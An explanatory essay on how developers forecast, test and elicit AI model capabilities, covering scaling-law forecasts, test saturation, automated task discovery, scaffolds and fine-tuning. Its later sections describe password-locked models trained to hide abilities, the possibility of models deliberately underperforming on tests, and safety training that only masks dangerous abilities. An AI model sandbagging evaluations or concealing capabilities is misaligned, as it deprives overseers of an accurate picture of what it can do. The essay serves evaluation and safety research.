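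The same skill can also serve both helpful and harmful uses, as Anthropic said of Mythos Preview's ability to repair and exploit software flaws. A developer can choose which tasks to reward, but it can't easily teach a model the understanding it needs to repair flaws without also teaching it what it needs to exploit them. The two abilities don't improve at a fixed ratio, though. Opus 4.6 was far better at repairing flaws than at exploiting them. A developer that had correctly forecast better repairs would therefore have known to worry about attacks, but not how much the model would improve at them.

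### Attempts to forecast particular tasks

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found that on 18 of them (39%), performance followed a simple curve as the loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, was too noisy to use or showed no trend. The pattern also depended on the experiment. On one test of common sense, performance went up and down in one group's models but followed a clean curve in another's, although both groups had used several of the same training datasets. The researchers say better techniques may overcome some of these problems, and two papers from 2026 improve on the older methods.

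In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) have the model read an expert's solution instead of writing its own. At each token, they record how highly the model ranked the expert's choice and how uncertain it was. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still rank the right steps highly, so these measurements can signal progress before the test score starts to rise.

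They tried this on a model with 7 billion weights, using versions saved during the first 80,000 steps of training to predict its scores after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as much compute. Across ten multiple-choice tests, the typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute alone. But the new method's error varied widely between tests. It was within 0.3 points on a test of everyday common sense but missed by 6.9 points on a science test where the forecast from compute was almost exactly right. A developer wouldn't have known beforehand which method to trust for each test.

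All of these errors come from one training run of one model, and the researchers predicted how that run would end, which is easier than predicting the abilities of a larger model. They did not forecast accuracy on hard reasoning tests or try the method on agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. The method also needs expert solutions, so someone must already have thought of the task.

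*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network instead of a formula to forecast a model's performance on tasks. The network bases its forecasts on the model's past scores and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked on families of models that weren't in its training data. An error of two points hardly matters if a model scores 60% on a general knowledge test, but it matters a great deal for a dangerous ability, since developers may need to know whether the model succeeds 0.5% or 2.5% of the time.

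Another approach is to look for warning signs inside the network. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tries to predict when a model will develop induction heads, which are parts of the network that detect a repeated pattern in a text and continue it. The researchers used a simpler mechanism that tends to appear earlier in training as the warning sign. To check for false alarms, they also trained models in which they had blocked the ability from developing. In simple artificial languages, the sign gave no false alarms in ten blocked runs. But when they built a language in which the simpler mechanism was useful in its own right, it gave false alarms in all ten. A combination of signs avoided false alarms in both settings and correctly predicted the order in which training runs would develop the ability.

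This unusually careful test suggests that some abilities can be predicted before they appear. But induction heads are a small mechanism that researchers already understood. To make the same kind of prediction about exploit development, a developer would need to know which parts of a network produce that ability and what those parts develop from.

### Which forecasts a developer can use

Forecasts are most dependable for averages, such as the loss or an index that combines many tests, because irregularities in individual tests partly cancel out. Even these forecasts can be wrong by enough to matter. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of Epoch AI's cyber trend, so a company that plans its safeguards around such a trend should be ready at least seven months earlier than the trend suggests.

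A developer can also forecast performance reasonably well on a task that closely resembles one it has already measured, if earlier models scored clearly above chance and the training data and methods haven't changed much. If its last three models repaired 40%, 50% and 58% of faults in a set of Python programs, it can expect the next one to repair somewhat more. It should first check the forecast against models it has already trained, since most of the 46 tasks that Lourie, Hu and Cho examined didn't follow a simple curve.

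A developer has no trend in scores to extrapolate when every earlier model has failed a long task. Those models may have got 50% of the steps right or 90%, and could have scored zero either way. Unless someone has measured how often they get individual steps right, the developer can't tell whether the next model will also fail or will succeed more often than not.

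## Why do test suites leave so much of a general-purpose model untested?

A developer that can't forecast an ability has to test for it, but a general-purpose model accepts far more kinds of task than anyone can test. Suppose a developer divides the model's possible uses into 50 fields, such as accounting and organic chemistry, and 20 types of task, such as summarising, planning and finding errors. The developer wants results in 10 languages, with 5 sets of tools, and at 4 task lengths from a minute to a week. That makes 50 × 20 × 10 × 5 × 4 = 200,000 combinations. Ten attempts at each, which is barely enough to estimate a success rate, would take two million test runs.

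The total depends on how the developer defines the categories, and some of the combinations make no sense. Others hardly need a separate test, since a model that can summarise a French lease can very likely summarise a Spanish one. The number of tests a developer needs therefore depends on how well a result in one combination predicts results in the others. A few dozen tests would be enough if the predictions were perfect, but the developer would have to test all 200,000 combinations if they were worthless.

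By testing a random sample of 2,000 combinations once each, or 1% of the total, the developer could estimate the model's overall success rate to within about two percentage points. But it would probably miss a narrow ability. If a dangerous skill shows up in only 20 of the 200,000 combinations, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%.

### Testing for known threats

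Developers mostly choose their safety tests differently, by starting from a *threat model*, an account of who might use the model to cause serious harm and what steps they would have to take. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer usually picks broad areas of risk, works with experts to write detailed scenarios, and builds tests from those scenarios. The areas are typically chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sophisticated cyberattacks; and AI systems that do AI research on their own. Some developers also test whether their models can deceive people or undermine human control.

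Focusing tests on dangerous capabilities is a sensible use of limited staff and time. Missing a model's ability to help make a pathogen could lead to many deaths, a far greater harm than missing its ability to write sonnets. The approach also worked for Mythos Preview, since Anthropic found the model's skill at exploits before general release.

Tests for dangerous capabilities depend heavily on the scenarios they are based on. If experts believe that novices fail to make biological weapons because they lack laboratory skills, the developer will test whether the model can coach a novice through laboratory work. If the experts are wrong about the obstacle, a model could do badly on that test and still be dangerous.

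Threat models also leave out whole fields. A model might become extremely good at finding loopholes in tax law, which could cost a government billions, and a test suite built around weapons, cyberattacks and AI research would not detect it. General tests of legal knowledge might also miss it, because interpreting a statute is a different skill from devising a scheme that no tax authority has seen. Even a careful developer can have such gaps, because experts in each field have to imagine the harm before anyone can write a test for it.

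Test suites also miss many combinations of skills. The 50 fields in the example make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. A convincing pension fraud might need knowledge of pension rules, fluent Portuguese and a good imitation of how a particular bank writes to its customers. A developer could find that the model does well on each of these separately and still not know whether it could carry out the fraud, because combining them may be harder than any one alone.

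Most tests also leave out groups of models working together. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing the dangerous capabilities of different models, measures what a model knows about a hazardous field, how well its safeguards hold under pressure and how usable its harmful answers are. It explicitly excludes models that pursue a goal over a long series of actions, models that coordinate with one another, and anything that happens in the physical world. These exclusions are reasonable for one research project, but a regulator who relied on its results would know nothing about how the models behave in groups.

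Testers leave gaps even within the fields they choose to test. When Carlini and colleagues searched for unknown software flaws with Mythos Preview, they concentrated on memory-safety bugs, where a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. They chose these bugs because much critical software is written in languages that allow them, a standard tool can confirm them automatically, and the team had long experience of exploiting them. As a result, there is probably less evidence of how well the model finds flaws that are harder to check, such as a mistake in the rules about who may open a file.

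### Tests that have become too easy

As models improve, developers partly lose track of their capabilities even in some fields they do test. A test reaches *saturation* when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Suppose a model gets 97 questions out of 100 right and its successor gets 98. The successor may be slightly better or much better, and the test can't show which. The developer still knows that both models can do tasks of this difficulty, but it hasn't measured how they do on harder ones.

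Cyber testing had this problem in 2026. Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview "mostly saturates" the internal and external benchmarks that Anthropic had used to track its models. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, published in July 2026, the security company Armadin had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks by giving its AI agents extra training and human expertise. Its co-founder David Slater said that by the end of 2025 the company considered those benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless". Armadin sells its own AI-driven security testing, so it has a reason to disparage the alternatives. But Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which Axios quotes, says of AI tests generally that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

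Researchers can write harder tests, and in cybersecurity they did so quickly. ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared within about a month of Mythos Preview's announcement, and both left the model room to improve. In late June, Irregular, a testing lab that works with OpenAI and Anthropic, released a benchmark that measures whether a model can achieve an attacker's aims, such as running code on someone else's machine or reaching a restricted network. Effort can therefore postpone saturation, at least in a field that attracts a lot of it. The Frontier Model Forum says that when a benchmark stops separating models, developers typically create harder variants or find new tasks. This work presumably takes time that the same people could have spent on fields with no tests at all.

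Another response is to give models long, messy jobs in the real world. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* cites two examples. In one, Nicholas Carlini used Claude agents to build a compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run) that could compile the core of the Linux operating system. In the other, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Such jobs are hard to saturate, and researchers can read the agents' logs to see where they went wrong. But the samples are small and people often have to step in, so a developer learns a lot about one kind of work but very little about the rest.

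### Using one model to test another

If people can't think of enough tests, a model might help. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, use one model, which they call the scientist, to devise tasks for another, the subject. The same model can fill both roles. Their program works in a loop:

1. It keeps an archive of the tasks found so far, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting. At each round it shows the scientist a random selection from the archive.
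2. The scientist proposes a new family of tasks, written as Python code, with specific examples, instructions for the subject and a way to score the answers. It checks its draft for errors and adjusts the difficulty according to how easily the subject solves the tasks.
3. The program finds the most similar tasks in the archive. The scientist compares the proposal with them and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
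4. The subject attempts the new tasks several times, reasoning step by step. The program scores the attempts, records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness, and adds the tasks to the archive.

The researchers ran this loop for 5,000 rounds, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as both scientist and subject. It produced 1,330 tasks that passed the novelty filter. The researchers' software grouped these into 25 clusters, including puzzles, code, creative writing and the interpretation of legal texts. Each task cost about $0.10 to create. Some of GPT-4o's successes and failures were surprising. It solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that the researchers couldn't find online. But when asked to reverse the order of the words in a sentence, capitalise each word and replace "dog" with "cat", it didn't replace "dog".

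People who checked the output for Lu and colleagues judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The researchers also compared the automatic scores with people's own verdicts on GPT-4o's answers and found an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines the share of answers accepted by the scorer that people also accepted with the share of answers accepted by people that the scorer also accepted. A score of 1 would mean complete agreement about which answers were correct. The scorer accepted slightly too many answers, and it agreed with people less on tasks they rated very difficult. Difficult tasks matter most to a developer looking for unexpected abilities.

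The search costs little, and it found tasks that a human team might not have thought of. But the range of tasks depends heavily on which model acts as the scientist. When Lu and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the subject and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the scientist, the same number of generations produced more than twice as many tasks, 2,873 in 46 clusters. Claude's tasks covered stranger subjects, such as biology inspired by quantum physics and languages for imaginary species. GPT-4o's abilities were the same in both runs, so neither total can be a count of them. Repeated runs with the same scientist gave similar collections of tasks, which shows that the method is stable, but it could still miss the same abilities every time.

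The experiments also used only text tasks that the subject answers in a single reply. If one of the five tool sets in the invented grid of 200,000 combinations is "no tools" and only the shortest tasks fit in one reply, such a search could reach only 10,000 combinations, or 5% of the total. Lu and colleagues recommend using the method to supplement existing tests, not replace them.

GPT-4o was released in May 2024, and a 2026 frontier model that works for hours with tools would need a different kind of search. Dai, Meinardus and colleagues at Sakana AI developed the task generator further in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026). In their version, the scientist must try to solve its own task, and the program runs the scoring code to catch faults before accepting the task. But they use the tasks to breed collections of small models by merging the weights of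 existing ones, not to list what a frontier model can do. They also filter out tasks that none of their models can solve. This makes sense for choosing between models, but an inventory needs to record failures too. Nobody seems to have published a comparable search of a 2026 frontier model.

### Estimating what a sample missed

After 5,000 generations, GPT-4o still judged about 20% of its proposals interestingly new, compared with about 27% across the whole run, so the search had slowed only a little. Lu and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the search hadn't found everything. The 20% doesn't measure what share of GPT-4o's abilities remained undiscovered.

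Statisticians use the *Good-Turing estimate* to estimate how much a sample has missed. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 requests at random from everything users ask a model to do and sorts them into kinds. If 120 of the requests are each the only one of their kind in the sample, then an estimated 120/1,000, or 12%, of all requests belong to kinds the sample missed. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) calls this unseen share the missing mass.

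The estimate works because any of the 1,000 requests could have been the last one drawn. The last request would be of a new kind if none of the other 999 were of the same kind, which is true for 120 of the 1,000. So after the developer had seen 999 requests, the chance that the next one would be of a new kind was about 12%.

The missing mass is a share of requests, so it doesn't show how many kinds are missing. The missing 12% could consist of 50 kinds that each come up fairly often or 50,000 that almost never do. A related formula predicts how many new kinds a larger sample would reveal. If n₁ kinds appeared once, n₂ twice and n₃ three times, then doubling the sample should reveal about n₁ − n₂ + n₃ − … more. With 120 kinds seen once, 50 seen twice, 20 seen three times and very few seen more often, that is about 90 new kinds. If the developer adds t times as many requests as the original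 sample contained (t = 1 doubles it), the formula becomes tn₁ − t²n₂ + t³n₃ − …. When t is large, the later terms can become very large and alternate in sign, which makes the estimate unstable, so researchers use a smoothed version that shrinks them.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied the smoothed version to language models. They asked models 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems, removed the invented ones and merged different names for the same theorem. GPT-4o named 702 genuine theorems, and the method estimated that the total would reach 1,189 with 100 times as many additional questions. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, named only 444, but its estimated total was 1,162. The two models may therefore be able to name about the same number of theorems.

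The researchers say that models typically revealed only 20–50% of their estimated knowledge, but the share varied widely. On the theorem test, seven of the nine models named more than half of their estimated total. The share also depended on what counted as an item. When the researchers accepted lemmas, laws, formulas and other mathematical results as well as theorems, GPT-4o's share fell from 59% to 40%. Naming a theorem is also a much smaller ability than proving one. The study is useful mainly for showing that the method requires asking the same question many times and counting how often each answer comes up.

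Good-Turing estimation assumes independent draws from a fixed source, and Automated Capability Discovery doesn't meet this requirement. The scientist sees some of the tasks already in the archive and is told to propose something different, which raises the share of new tasks, perhaps by a lot. The filter also discards near-repeats instead of counting them, so nobody knows how many kinds of task came up exactly once. And the proposals are limited to what the scientist can think of, which isn't a random sample of what the subject can do. The scientist could run out of new proposals, bringing the figure down to zero, while thousands of the subject's abilities remained untested.

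A developer could take a random sample of its users' requests, sort them into kinds and properly estimate what share of actual use its tests had missed. The estimate would be useful, but it has drawbacks for safety. A new model has no users before release, and an older model's users may have stopped asking for things it couldn't do. Rare requests also add almost nothing to the missed share. If one request in ten million is for help with a weapon, a developer's tests could cover 99.9% of use without including any request of that kind.

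### Predicting results on untested tasks

A developer can also try to predict how a model would do on a task without running it. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) combines such predictions with automated search. A language model divides a field into capabilities and writes tasks for each one. A program then maps the capabilities so that those with similar descriptions lie close together. The program tests the model being evaluated on some capabilities, estimates its scores on the others from their positions on the map, and uses the estimates to choose the most informative capability to test next.

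This saves a lot of testing if capabilities with similar descriptions have similar scores. They often will, but not always. "Finds flaws in software" and "exploits flaws in software" are very similar descriptions, yet Claude Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws and almost always failed to exploit them.

Another approach relies on the way scores rise and fall together. Imagine a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. If models that do well in maths also tend to do well in coding and science, a few numbers per model, called *common factors*, may be enough to reproduce most of the table. With two factors, a simple version of the idea is

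score ≈ σ(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b)

where c₁ and c₂ describe the model, w₁, w₂ and b describe the test, and σ is the S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Once a developer has worked out c₁ and c₂ from the tests that a new model has taken, it can estimate the model's score on a test that only other models have taken.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) found that a small number of general abilities could account for the performance of about 100 public models. On this account, model families differ in how efficiently they turn training compute into these abilities, but the relationship between the abilities and test scores is the same for all of them. The paper also reports that results from simpler tests precisely predicted how well models such as GPT-4 would do as agents. This is encouraging for developers because agentic tests are slow and expensive.

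But the formula requires each test's values of w₁, w₂ and b, which come from the scores of models that have already taken that test. Common factors can therefore predict a new model's score on an established test, but not on a task that no model has attempted. Most of the untested combinations that worry a developer are tasks of this kind.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by measuring what each task requires. They wrote scoring guides for 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, understanding other people's beliefs, and knowledge of the natural sciences. A language model used these guides to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, scoring each demand from 0 (none) to 5 or more. The researchers also tested 15 language models. A model's score for an ability is the level of demand at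 which it succeeds half the time, according to *ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of the research.

This lets a developer compare a profile of the model's abilities with a profile of the task's demands. In a shortened example from Zhou and colleagues, a model has four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the task demands level 4 of the second ability and the model has only level 2. The demand ratings come from reading the task, so no other model has to attempt it first.

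The profiles also show gaps in existing tests. Many benchmarks cover only a narrow range of difficulty or depend on abilities they weren't meant to measure. For example, a test of logical reasoning may require specialist knowledge. Microsoft notes that the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on a more demanding one. A developer that used only the easier test might not realize it had left harder reasoning untested.

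To make predictions, Zhou and colleagues train a statistical model on the ratings and past results. According to Microsoft, it predicted success or failure on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. How impressive that is depends on how often the models succeeded. If a model gets 80% of the questions right, predicting success every time would be 80% accurate.

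*Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives two comparisons that are more informative, both between the demand-based method and a language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions. The first is calibration, or whether a model succeeds on about 70% of the tasks where the predictor gives it a 70% chance. On new kinds of task, the average error was 0.022 for the demand-based method and 0.075 for the fine-tuned model. The second is how well the predictor ranks tasks the model will solve above those it won't, and the demand-based method was only marginally better at this. It therefore gives a developer more trustworthy probabilities, but it isn't much better at picking out which tasks the model will fail.

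All 63 tasks also came from existing benchmarks, so people had already thought of them and found a way to score them. The 18 scales draw mainly on research into human and animal abilities. If a model succeeds through an ability that none of the scales covers, the predictor could be badly wrong about a task, and the developer couldn't tell from the profile.

### Newer models are not better at everything

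Common factors and ability profiles work best when a better model is better at every task. But a footnote to *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite. A newer model can therefore have a higher average score and still lack some of the abilities that an earlier one had.

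AISI describes this work as forthcoming, and some of the apparent declines could be chance. If a newer model's true success rate on a task is 60% and an older model's is 50%, and each makes five attempts, there is about a 26% chance that the newer model will record fewer successes. So if AISI made only a few attempts at each task, noise alone could produce figures in this range. But at least some of the unevenness is probably real, because Microsoft also found that newer models generally outperform older ones but not consistently across all 18 abilities, and Mythos Preview improved much more in cybersecurity than in most other areas.

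If so, a developer can't assume that a new model has all the abilities of the last one, so it has to repeat old tests as well as run new ones. Unevenness also weakens a common argument for releasing a model. The Frontier Model Forum describes "relative" assessments, in which a developer compares a new model's scores with those of an earlier model that it judged safe enough to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, for example, the developer may conclude that it poses no more biological risk. These comparisons often use general tests of science and reasoning because scores on them tend to rise and fall with more specialised abilities. But if newer models can get worse at some tasks while improving on average, a model with a lower average could presumably be better at a few tasks, and one of those might be dangerous. The forum recognises this problem and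 suggests that experts look for narrow areas where a model may have improved more than its general scores suggest.

Predictions can still greatly reduce the testing a developer has to do, but they are least reliable for the exceptions it most needs to find. Even if the 88% accuracy held across all 200,000 combinations in the invented example, which is optimistic, the predictor would be wrong about 24,000 of them, and the developer wouldn't know which. A developer would naturally test tasks where the predicted chance of success is close to 50%, since those results are the most uncertain, but it also has to test some tasks that it expects the model to fail. An unexpected ability may well turn up where the predictor gave the model a 2% chance.

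## How much does the result depend on how the model is asked?

After choosing a task to test, a developer still has to get the model to do its best at it, which is called elicitation. In 2024, METR showed that better elicitation changed the results on certain agentic tasks much more than switching to a different version of the model did, as Gringras and Salahshoor recount. Elicitation can be as simple as rewording a question or as involved as retraining the model on examples written by experts.

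### Prompts, examples and tools

The cheapest methods change only the text the model reads. A tester can put a few solved examples before the question, suggest a way to break the job into parts, or ask the model to show its working. None of this requires further training, though longer prompts and answers cost more to process. Good prompts can bring out whatever the weights can already produce as text, but to see what the model would do if it could search the web or run its own code, the tester has to connect it to tools.

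A prompt that gives the model a lot of help may supply the ability instead of revealing it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) use the example of translating single words from French to English. They consider it reasonable to tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but not to paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt. This rule makes sense for finding out what is in the weights. But someone who wants to misuse a model can give it help like a dictionary, so a developer worried about misuse should probably test the model with and without such help and record which results used it.

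Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put methods as different as prompts and web browsers on one scale. Suppose a model trained with an amount of compute C scores 40% on a maths test, or 55% with a calculator. They ask how much compute, C′, it would have taken to train a model that scores 55% without the calculator, assuming that the developer trains both models as efficiently as possible. If the answer is five times as much, the calculator's *compute-equivalent gain* is C′/C = 5. Some of their estimates were:

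| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off training cost (share of original training compute) | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
| Web browser | Over 13 on a question-answering test | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
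| Calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Agent scaffold | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times higher |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | About 0.31% | Unchanged |

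Most of the techniques in the survey gave a gain of more than 5, and their one-off cost was usually under 1% of the original training cost. The survey's estimate for the compute cost of training GPT-4 is around $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000. Some techniques cost less than 0.01%, or under $5,000. These figures exclude the salaries of the people who develop the technique. Many people who could never afford to train a frontier model could therefore improve one, if they had access to it.

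The individual estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues based them on results in other people's papers and ran no experiments of their own. A gain of "over 20" may mean only that a small model with tools beat one trained with 20 times as much compute. Each gain also applies only to the test in question. For example, a calculator helps a model only with arithmetic, even if matching that gain through training would take five times as much compute and improve nearly everything the model does.

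The survey is now mostly of historical interest, because many newer models reason step by step without a special prompt. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues return to the question and point out that agent scaffolds have become much more complex since 2023. A scaffold may now give the model written guidance for particular kinds of task, call other models, and have the model summarise and criticise its own work.

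### Scaffolds and cooperating copies

CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. In December 2025 the team that maintains it had just published a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5, using the team's standard scaffold. About a week later, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told them he had got a far better result with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold for programming. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the team confirmed the improvement. Opus 4.5 scored 78% with Claude Code, and 95% after the team corrected grading errors.

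The same change of scaffold raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 44% to 62% and Sonnet 4's from 33% to 47%, but lowered the older Opus 4.1's by almost 10 points. The team isn't sure why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or the standard scaffold's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered stronger ones. The team had assumed it could use one scaffold to compare all models, but that no longer works.

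Testing a model in the scaffold its maker built for it does not always give a clear advantage, however. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (February 2026) compares those two scaffolds with METR's simpler general-purpose ones. Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and in ReAct, a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. When METR repeatedly resampled its results to see how far they depended on chance, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples. GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, beat METR's own scaffold in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

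Claude Code nearly doubled Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench but made no clear difference on METR's tasks. One possible reason is that CORE-Bench's standard scaffold, used as the baseline, suited Opus 4.5 worse than METR's did. The tasks also differed. METR notes that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, whereas its tests run without a user. In those tests, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering to do more if the user wanted. Because the effect of a scaffold varies this much, these experiments don't justify correcting other test scores by a fixed amount, such as adding 30 points for a good scaffold.

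*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is a more systematic comparison. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace tested five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each question. The first scaffold was ReAct. In the second, the model wrote a complete plan before it had any tools, then carried out the plan from a fresh prompt. The third gave the model three roles: a planner, an actor that did the work and a rater that reviewed it.

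On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only 6 for GPT-5.5. Before the experiment, Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. The results didn't support this. Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three Claude models, gained the most from the more structured scaffolds on the harder questions.

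The 28-point gap excludes runs that failed because of a software fault. When Starace counted those runs as wrong answers, the gap fell to 14 points. ReAct also had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, so part of the gap may come from the tools. To save money, he ran every model with its reasoning mode off. The experiment is good evidence that the scaffold can matter a lot for a 2026 model, but weaker evidence of how much it matters in normal use.

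The results for cooperating copies are even harder to generalise from. Starace's three-role team beat ReAct on the harder questions for the Claude models, but not for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview or GPT-5.5. In METR's Triframe scaffold, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals. METR's preliminary measurements showed roughly the opposite pattern, with GPT-5 doing better with Triframe and Claude Opus 4.5 doing better with plain ReAct. The models, tasks and scaffolds all differed, so the two results don't contradict each other. But testers can't tell in advance whether a given model will work better alone or as a team, so they have to try both.

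Tuning scaffolds takes skilled labour. According to Starace, METR spent two to three weeks of engineers' time tuning them for two of the models in its time-horizon research, and did less for the rest, so some of the measured difference between models may come from how much tuning each one received.

A tester may also choose a weak scaffold on purpose. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI explains that it uses a simple scaffold and a low token budget to keep results measurable and comparable over time, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. A fixed set-up is right for following a trend, but a developer looking for the limit of one model's ability needs the best set-up it can find for that model, so one test can't do both well. A reader who mistakes a trend figure for a limit will underestimate the model.

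### Fine-tuning and models that do not refuse

Fine-tuning here means training a finished model a little further on the task the developer wants to measure. The developer can show it good answers to copy, or let it make attempts and reward the successful ones. This may bring out an ability that nobody has found the right prompt for. The computing costs little compared with the original training, but the examples may be expensive because experts often have to write them. Fine-tuning also requires access to the model's weights or to a fine-tuning service, which outside testers often lack.

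Refusals can also hide what a model knows. A model that declines to discuss pathogens will score zero on a test about pathogens, whatever it knows. Developers therefore test a *helpful-only* version, trained to comply with any request. They can use the same version for tests in every dangerous field. It is worth the effort because, as Greenblatt and colleagues note, a growing body of research suggests that many safety techniques only hide a dangerous ability, and people regularly discover new prompts that get around these techniques.

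A helpful-only model can still perform below its ability. For instance, it may have learned to imitate how a person would answer when a different approach would have worked better. It might also underperform deliberately. Fine-tuning on the task itself is the usual remedy for both problems.

### Hiding an ability to see who can find it

To test how well fine-tuning reveals hidden abilities, researchers need a model with a hidden ability whose strength they know. Natural cases are rare and nobody knows their true limits, so Greenblatt and colleagues made their own. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password. The models' scores with the password showed how strong the hidden ability was.

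Most of the models had about 7 billion weights. For the programming test, a DeepSeek model learned to copy the poor answers of a model with 1 billion weights unless it was given the password. Other tests covered mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

Fine-tuning on good examples worked very well. A single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, while the multiple-choice test took a few hundred. Training on one locked subject also tended to unlock others, even when the researchers had locked each with a different password. But training on a subject that they had never locked was not very effective at unlocking the others. A developer who fine-tunes a model on harmless tasks may therefore fail to bring out an ability that is hidden only on dangerous ones.

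Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, worked less well. The locked models ended up better than Llama but often far below their true level, and more demonstrations didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, so this result weakens the conclusions anyone can draw from that test.

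They also tried rewarding correct answers instead of using demonstrations. In one version, the model produced 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did worse in mathematics, because the model was imitating another model so bad at maths that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward. The method recovered nothing from a model that the researchers had locked to produce random text.

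These results may overstate how well fine-tuning reveals hidden abilities. The researchers had first trained the models to be good at the tasks, so a strong ability was hidden by a simple rule about a password, and a little training could remove the rule. GPT-3's successors had no such rule against step-by-step reasoning. They didn't do it when asked in the usual way, and the cause may have been much more diffuse. Greenblatt and colleagues list this possible difference among their concerns, along with the possibility that real models might less often produce, by chance, a good answer that a tester could reward.

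They partly checked the first concern with very small models that they locked from the start of training rather than afterwards. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many demonstrations, which was still a small number. This makes it less likely that the main result depends on the lock being superficial, but it doesn't show that naturally hidden abilities are as easy to recover.

### When fine-tuning sets an upper limit

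METR's Beth Barnes said she would be reassured by a model that failed to learn a skill even after direct training on it. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains when that reassurance would be justified. The paper comes from Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Greenblatt and Roger worked when they published the password experiments. If a developer fine-tunes a model on some tasks and it then scores low on similar ones, the score is an upper limit on the model's ability only if whatever makes it underperform on the test also affects it during training, the training penalises that underperformance, and the penalty corrects it.

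The second condition fails when the demonstrations are worse than what the model could produce by itself. A model that learns to copy a mediocre chemist will give mediocre answers. The developer can compensate for a while by putting more effort into the demonstrations, such as having a person spend a week preparing a good version of something the model does in five minutes. But this becomes expensive, and it stops working once the model can do things that no available expert can demonstrate or even recognise as good.

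Training a model on demonstrations can also fail when the demonstrations are excellent but show a human way of working. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, models check their score about eight times as often as the human experts do. This probably suits them better than thinking for an hour and making one careful change, because they can try many small changes quickly. A model trained to copy the experts might do worse than before, and the developer would have measured how well it imitates people. Rewarding results avoids this problem, provided the model tries the successful approach at least occasionally. If it doesn't, a person can suggest approaches, but only ones they have thought of.

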